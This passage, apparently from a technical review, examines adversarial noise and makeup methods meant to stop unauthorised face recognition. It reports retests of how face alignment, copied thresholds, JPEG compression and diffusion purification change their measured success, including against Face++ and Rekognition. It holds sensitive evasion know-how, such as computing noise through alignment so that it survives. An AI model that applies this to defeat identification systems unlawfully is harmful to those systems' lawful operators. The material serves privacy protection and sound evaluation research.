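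Merino and King chose Fawkes partly because, in their view, it doesn't alter facial structure or make a face look more masculine or feminine. Interviews by Logas and colleagues suggest that it can. The transgender participant saw a different brow and jaw in both her Fawkes and LowKey pictures. She was pleased with the change, but the participant who got a moustache from LowKey was not. A formula that compares pixels or textures would give a change the same score whether or not the person liked it.

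The scale has a similar gap. The interviewees included eight Black and four Asian people, but most of the people whose answers shaped the final eight statements were white, and all lived in the United States. Logas and colleagues suggested testing whether other populations need their own version.

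## Retesting the methods under realistic conditions, 2025–2026

An attack's success rate depends on how the photograph is prepared for the recogniser. In most published tests, researchers shrink the whole photograph to 112×112 pixels. A working system aligns and crops the face first, so the noise reaches its recogniser at a different size and position. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues published a detailed check of how much this difference matters.

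The researchers read the released code or papers of 13 methods from 2021 to 2026. Only TIP-IM, one of the earliest, detected and aligned faces before scoring them. AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and two others cropped the picture to the detector's box without aligning it. Seven, including DiffAM, GIFT and DiffProtect, used the whole picture. For two of these seven, no test script was available, so the researchers relied on the attack code. The paper on Adv-CPG doesn't describe how faces were prepared for scoring. Salar and colleagues' code crops the face when testing impersonation but uses the whole picture when testing dodging.

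### The same files after alignment

To measure the effect, Parlayıcı and colleagues altered 1,000 FFHQ portraits and scored the same files twice, first as whole photographs and then after alignment. They counted a dodge when an altered portrait's similarity to its original fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each case at a false-accept rate of 1%.

The researchers used two kinds of noise. MI-FGSM could change every pixel by up to 16 steps. SSM-Attack uses a network to set the limit for each pixel, up to about 26 steps, and concentrates the noise on the face. SSM-Attack is the researchers' own method and was under review elsewhere when they published the retest. They disclosed this and used the method unmodified. The correction lowers SSM-Attack's success rate, but the method still does better than the earlier noise methods they rescored. Because they were testing their own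 method, an independent group should repeat the comparison.

| Noise and recognisers | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Aligned face, noise computed through alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, four standard recognisers | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| SSM-Attack, four standard recognisers | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| MI-FGSM, three newer recognisers | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| SSM-Attack, three newer recognisers | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

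Alignment reduced MI-FGSM's success by 56% on the standard recognisers and almost eliminated it on newer ones, which no method had used as surrogates. One surrogate had received pixel values scaled in a way its developers did not intend. When the researchers fixed this and generated the noise again, the reduction on the standard recognisers was 36%.

The last column shows a remedy. In about half of the iterations, the software computes the noise from the embedding f(A(x + δ)), where A is the alignment step and f is the surrogate. In the rest, it uses the shrunken whole photograph, so the noise works on both aligned faces and whole photographs. It also moves the five landmarks slightly at random each time, because face detectors disagree about their positions by about 3 pixels. LowKey had already computed its noise through alignment in 2021, but most later work dropped the practice.

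A difference between success rates can hide the size of an effect, because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. In the earlier test of different budgets, alignment cost MI-FGSM only 2.7 points at 8 steps but 22.2 points at 16. The researchers therefore looked for a measure that needs no threshold. A photograph dodges by the margin τ − c, where τ is the threshold and c the similarity to its original. Moving from whole photographs (w) to aligned faces (a) changes the margin by

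(τₐ − τ_w) − (cₐ − c_w).

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself in both cases, so its margin changes only by τₐ − τ_w. Subtracting this from the altered photograph's margin change leaves Δ = c_w − cₐ, which is negative if alignment raises the recogniser's similarity score between the altered photograph and its original. Δ stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 for budgets of 8 to 32 steps, so alignment's effect on similarity barely depended on the budget.

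Comparing a portrait with its own original is a severe test, since a real gallery would usually hold other photographs of the person. Parlayıcı and colleagues also compared altered portraits of 142 celebrities with one to nine other photographs of each. MI-FGSM noise prevented every match for 92.1% of the celebrities on whole photographs and 64.6% after alignment. SSM-Attack did so for 100% and 96%, respectively.

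### Fine noise depends on which pixels the software reads

Alignment rotates, crops and resizes the face, and the researchers added these changes one at a time to measure the effect of each. MI-FGSM lost 30.9 points overall. Resizing accounted for 26.6 points of loss, cropping for 4.7 and rotation for 1.5, while the noise displaced the detected landmarks, which helped the attack by 1.8 points. Resizing causes two separate problems.

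The effect of fine noise can depend on exactly where the software samples the photograph. Shrinking 256 pixels to 112 means taking one value roughly every 2.3 pixels. To simplify, suppose the noise along a row of pixels alternates between +16 and −16 steps, and the software reads every second pixel, so that it always reads +16. If it starts one pixel further along, it always reads −16, and the noise pushes the recogniser in the opposite direction. If it reads halfway between neighbouring pixels and averages them, the noise cancels out.

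Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the small image, or about 1.1 pixels of the photograph, and keeping everything else the same. Against the recogniser IR152, MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. A quarter-pixel shift lowered it to 28.0%. SSM-Attack, whose noise is coarser, lost at most 3.5 percentage points on any recogniser.

FaceNet was the exception, with MI-FGSM losing only 11 points on it. This is probably because FaceNet takes images of 160×160 pixels while its three surrogates take 112×112, so the noise that worked on FaceNet had already worked despite a change of sampling positions. When the researchers made FaceNet sample the photograph as the surrogates do, the loss from alignment grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Some of the apparent transfer between recognisers in ordinary tests therefore arises because the surrogate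 and the target shrink the photograph in the same way.

### A larger face, and noise in the right place

The other problem is scale. The aligned crop shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to 112, while a whole-photograph test shrinks the full 256, so the face reaches the recogniser 1.28 times larger in the aligned crop. Noise patterns that are the right size for the whole-photograph test are therefore too large after alignment.

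SSM-Attack suffers mainly from changes in face size. The researchers kept the noise the same and varied the size of the face. Success against IR152 was 95.3% when the size matched the whole-photograph test, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times larger and 52.3% at 1.47 times. Results on LADN, a collection of portraits already framed almost like an aligned crop, independently support this. SSM-Attack lost much less there than on FFHQ, while MI-FGSM still lost heavily.

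The researchers then tested the position and fineness of the noise separately by making four versions of one attack, all with the same average budget of 16 steps. The budget was either even across the picture or concentrated on the face, and the noise was either fine, with its own value for every pixel, or coarse. For coarse noise, the software computed a 64×64 grid and enlarged it to 256×256, so each value spread over a patch about 4 pixels wide.

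| Budget and noise | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Points lost to a half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, fine | 60.1% | 38.4% | 31.2 |
| On the face, fine | 92.9% | 86.0% | 16.6 |
| Even, coarse | 41.3% | 31.5% | 0.4 |
| On the face, coarse | 91.8% | 87.6% | 0.2 |

Coarse noise hardly reacts to the shift, but with an even budget it also works less well than fine noise, even on aligned faces. Concentrating the budget on the face raises success far more and reduces the loss from alignment. That comparison is not quite fair, since a concentrated budget reaches 32 steps in places while an even one never exceeds 16. It puts the strongest noise where the recogniser gets most of its information, which is also where people look. (The first two figures in the second row match those for SSM-Attack to the decimal, although they come from a different attack on fewer portraits. This may be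 a coincidence.)

### Thresholds copied since 2021

Ten of the 13 methods use the same four thresholds, one for each standard recogniser. Each threshold is supposed to give a false-accept rate of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to a July 2021 version of Adv-Makeup's code. The code of seven later methods contains the same values to six decimal places, and none of the papers explains how the thresholds were calculated.

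To check this, the researchers applied them to the 500 unaltered portraits they had used to set their own thresholds, first as whole photographs and then as aligned faces.

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Threshold for 1%, whole photographs | False accepts at copied threshold, whole photographs | False accepts at copied threshold, aligned faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
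| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.4% | 0.8% |

The copied thresholds suit aligned faces fairly well, but they are too low for whole photographs. Whole portraits of different people have similar backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity scores. A second test, with one photograph each of 500 celebrities, showed the same pattern, with false accept rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs.

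A match threshold that is too low makes impersonation look more successful than it is and dodging look less so. Most papers on makeup and generated faces emphasise impersonation, so this error makes their results look better.

Cropping to the detector's box, as AMT-GAN and three other methods do, did not give results between those for whole photographs and aligned faces, although the researchers had expected it to. On one of the three newer recognisers, noise computed for whole photographs succeeded only 10% of the time on boxes, compared with 20% to 24% on aligned faces. A threshold set on aligned faces also let through 2.6% to 8.9% of strangers when applied to boxes.

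### AMT-GAN, DiffAM and TIP-IM rescored

The researchers ran the released code of AMT-GAN and DiffAM. On whole photographs, AMT-GAN's impersonation rate was 30.2% at the copied thresholds but 14.1% at thresholds that actually give 1% false accepts. DiffAM's rate fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. Aligning the faces made little difference to AMT-GAN, whose rate was 12.8%, but raised DiffAM's rate by 8.1 points, almost entirely because of MobileFace. The copied thresholds therefore inflated the figures for these two methods, whereas the missing alignment mainly explains MI-FGSM's inflated dodging figures.

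Parlayıcı and colleagues could not reproduce the published figures, so their results do not correct those figures directly. DiffAM's paper reports an average success rate of 75.79%, but the method's own code, run on the same pictures, gave 30.8%. The difference must therefore come from how the pictures were made, not from how the researchers scored them. The paper averages over five reference photographs of makeup, while the released settings use one. Using all five for one target person raised the rate from 33.8% to 40.0%, and the rest of the gap is unexplained. Against IRSE50, DiffAM's success rate ranged from 49% to 81% depending on the makeup and from 2% to 64% depending on the target person.

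AMT-GAN's published success rates vary too. The Adv-CPG and DiffAM papers both report results for the same collection of portraits with the same copied thresholds, but one gives an average of about 45% over the four recognisers and the other about 30%. The rerun's result is close to the lower figure.

TIP-IM's dodging success rose from 17.8% on whole photographs to 42.9% on aligned faces, with gains on all four recognisers. Its software computes the noise on the aligned crop, so tests on whole photographs resize the noise wrongly. On whole photographs, TIP-IM came last of four noise methods by 42 points, but on aligned faces it was within the range of the other three. The rerun used different target people and surrogates from the original, so 42.9% is not a fair measure of TIP-IM's full strength.

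### Face++ and Rekognition in 2026

Commercial services are a useful check because they detect and align faces themselves. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent about 100 altered portraits to Face++ and Amazon's Rekognition. The noise was computed without using the recogniser IR152. The table compares the results from the services with the laboratory results on IR152. The Face++ threshold corresponds to 1% false accepts on 300 pairs of strangers, and the Rekognition threshold is the default similarity of 80.

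| Noise | IR152, whole photograph | IR152, aligned face | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| MI-FGSM, computed through alignment | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| SSM-Attack, computed through alignment | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

The aligned results predict those on Face++ with an average error of 7 points, compared with 32 for whole photographs. Rekognition was harder to evade than either laboratory test suggested. With so few portraits, each rate is uncertain by roughly 6 to 10 points in either direction, but computing the noise through alignment raised the rate by at least 27 points in every case.

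Rekognition's customers could also lower the threshold a long way without letting many strangers through, because none of the 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10 out of 100. At a threshold of 10, even SSM-Attack computed through alignment succeeded only 21% of the time. But with 300 pairs tested, the true false-accept rate at that threshold could be as high as about 1.2%. That would be far too high for searching a large gallery, so a threshold of 10 would not suit every use. The researchers did not send AMT-GAN's or DiffAM's pictures to either service.

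### When the company uses another face detector

The face detector can also matter. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three kinds of noise (LowKey, TIP-IM and MI-FGSM). The attacker knew the recogniser, ArcFace, but not which of seven face detectors the system used to crop the picture.

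Noise worked almost every time when it was computed with the same face detector the system used. Success stayed at 98% or more when MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLOv8, which crop faces similarly, were swapped for one another. Other combinations did much worse. LowKey noise computed with the detector CenterFace worked on only 22% of photographs when the system used OpenCV's detector, a drop of 78 points. The resizing method rarely made much difference as long as the crop stayed the same.

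Noise can also shift the crop around the face. When Croft and colleagues reran the same detector on the altered photographs, its box overlapped the original one by about 93%. For LowKey, this shift raised the average similarity to the original from −0.58 to −0.30, making the noise less effective. Computing the noise over several detectors and sizes at once raised LowKey's success against OpenCV's detector from 66% to 90% when the attack started from MTCNN.

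These experiments did not align the faces. Alignment removes much of the variation between detectors because it maps the landmarks to the same template. When Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace, MI-FGSM's success on aligned faces rose only from 24.4% to 25.2%. The two studies are therefore compatible, and changing the detector probably matters most for systems that crop faces without aligning them.

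The strength of the noise in the experiments with seven detectors is unclear. The paper lists budgets of 8 and 12 steps but reports an average PSNR of about 12.5 dB, which means a root-mean-square change of about 60 steps. The budgets and the PSNR cannot both be right if PSNR has its usual meaning. Croft and colleagues expected success to fall more sharply under a strict noise budget, so the high success rates they report may not apply to faint noise.

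### JPEG compression

Social networks usually compress uploaded photographs. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from an even tone to a fine chequerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. This removes many of the fine patterns, and fine noise along with them.

In *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much JPEG compression weakens the attacks and proposed a simple fix. At every iteration, their software shrinks the picture to half size, updates the noise and enlarges the result, which smooths the noise. The table shows results for impersonating strangers on MobileFace, with noise computed on IRSE50 at a budget of 10 steps and a false-accept rate of 0.1%. Lower JPEG quality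 means stronger compression.

| JPEG quality | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 73.6% | 82.3% |
| 75 | 55.5% | 73.6% |
| 50 | 51.2% | 67.1% |
| 25 | 39.6% | 60.1% |

Smoothing helped even without compression, probably because broader patterns depend less on the details of one surrogate. The effect was similar on most of the other recognisers, though all success rates were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

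Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, changed the surrogates instead. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on the broad features of a picture, so noise computed on it is coarser. They combined a strongly trained surrogate with a more lightly trained one, which adds patterns of medium fineness that mostly survive JPEG compression. With a budget of 16 steps, their noise prevented 96.9% of matches on one unseen recogniser without compression and 95.9% at JPEG quality 50, while LowKey fell from 83.4% to 78.7%.

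Compression mattered even less on Face++. The strongest combination prevented 72.7% of matches without compression and 74.3% at quality 50, and even plain FGSM rose from 46.5% to 50.8%. These small rises are probably due to chance. In a test on everyday objects instead of faces, Zhang and colleagues also found that simply deleting the fine part of existing noise weakens it when the picture isn't compressed.

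In the retest by Parlayıcı and colleagues, compressing whole photographs at JPEG quality 30 lowered SSM-Attack's dodging success only from 93.2% to 92.0%, while MI-FGSM's fell from 55.9% to 28.7%. The compression in an ordinary upload can therefore cut the effect of fine noise by about half, but it has little effect on coarse noise on the face.

### Purification by the recognition company

Compression weakens adversarial noise by accident, but a company can also clean photographs on purpose. The usual tool is DiffPure, which the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes as the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. It adds random noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. Salar and colleagues explain that the more random noise the company adds, the harder it becomes to distinguish an altered picture from an unaltered one, so the model draws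 an ordinary face from either.

With α = 0.9 in the diffusion formula from the section on image generators, a model that works on pixels keeps about 95% of the picture's strength and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 40 steps. Adversarial noise of 12.5 steps, typical of MI-FGSM at a budget of 16, shrinks to about 12 steps and is lost in the random noise. But averaging over a patch of 10×10 pixels reduces the random noise to about 4 steps, while a coarse change of 12 steps in one direction remains. By this arithmetic, purification should remove fine noise more easily than coarse noise or a coloured eyelid. Removing coarse changes takes more random noise, which also erases details that distinguish one person from another.

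Direct evidence on faces is scarce, and some of it suggests the opposite. *Fragile by Design* (2025) tested protective noise on portraits against DreamBooth, a technique that trains an image generator to draw new pictures of a particular person. After the portraits went through ordinary filtering or DiffPure, DreamBooth could again reproduce the person's face. One method's fine noise tended to survive purification better than the others' noise, but its protection was still inadequate. A generator that learns a face may respond to noise differently from a recogniser, so this result may not hold for face recognition.

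A company might not purify every picture, because doing so takes far longer than computing an embedding and can blur the differences between people. It could instead purify only photographs that produce no strong match, much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues proposed for a retrained recogniser. The user cannot know in advance whether a company will do this.

### Are generated changes sturdier than noise?

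DiffProtect reports that its pictures survived a diffusion-based defence better than noise did, and attributes this to changes in facial features being hard to remove. In the half-pixel test, though, resistance to the shift came from the coarseness of the change, which makeup happens to have. AMT-GAN lost 2.0 points and DiffAM 1.2, while plain MI-FGSM lost about 31 on average. Those figures alone seem to support DiffProtect's explanation, but coarse noise made without a generator lost only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

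The generators held up somewhat better under alignment. AMT-GAN's loss was too small to distinguish from zero, and DiffAM gained, while coarse noise lost 9.8 points when its budget was spread evenly and 4.2 when it was concentrated on the face. However, the rates measure different things, since the makeup methods were tested on impersonation and the noise on dodging. A method that succeeds only 14% of the time also has little room to drop. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not rescore any of the methods that search a generator's latent space for each photograph, such as GIFT, or test any generated pictures under compression.

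The calculation in the section on visibility suggests that noise in patches several pixels wide is easier to see than fine grain, and SSM-Attack puts its strongest changes on the face. Its pictures score better than MI-FGSM's on computed measures of image quality, with an SSIM of 0.890 against 0.641 and an LPIPS of 0.112 against 0.318. They still have a root-mean-square change of about 10 steps across the whole picture, and more on the face. The researchers did not ask any viewers to judge the pictures.
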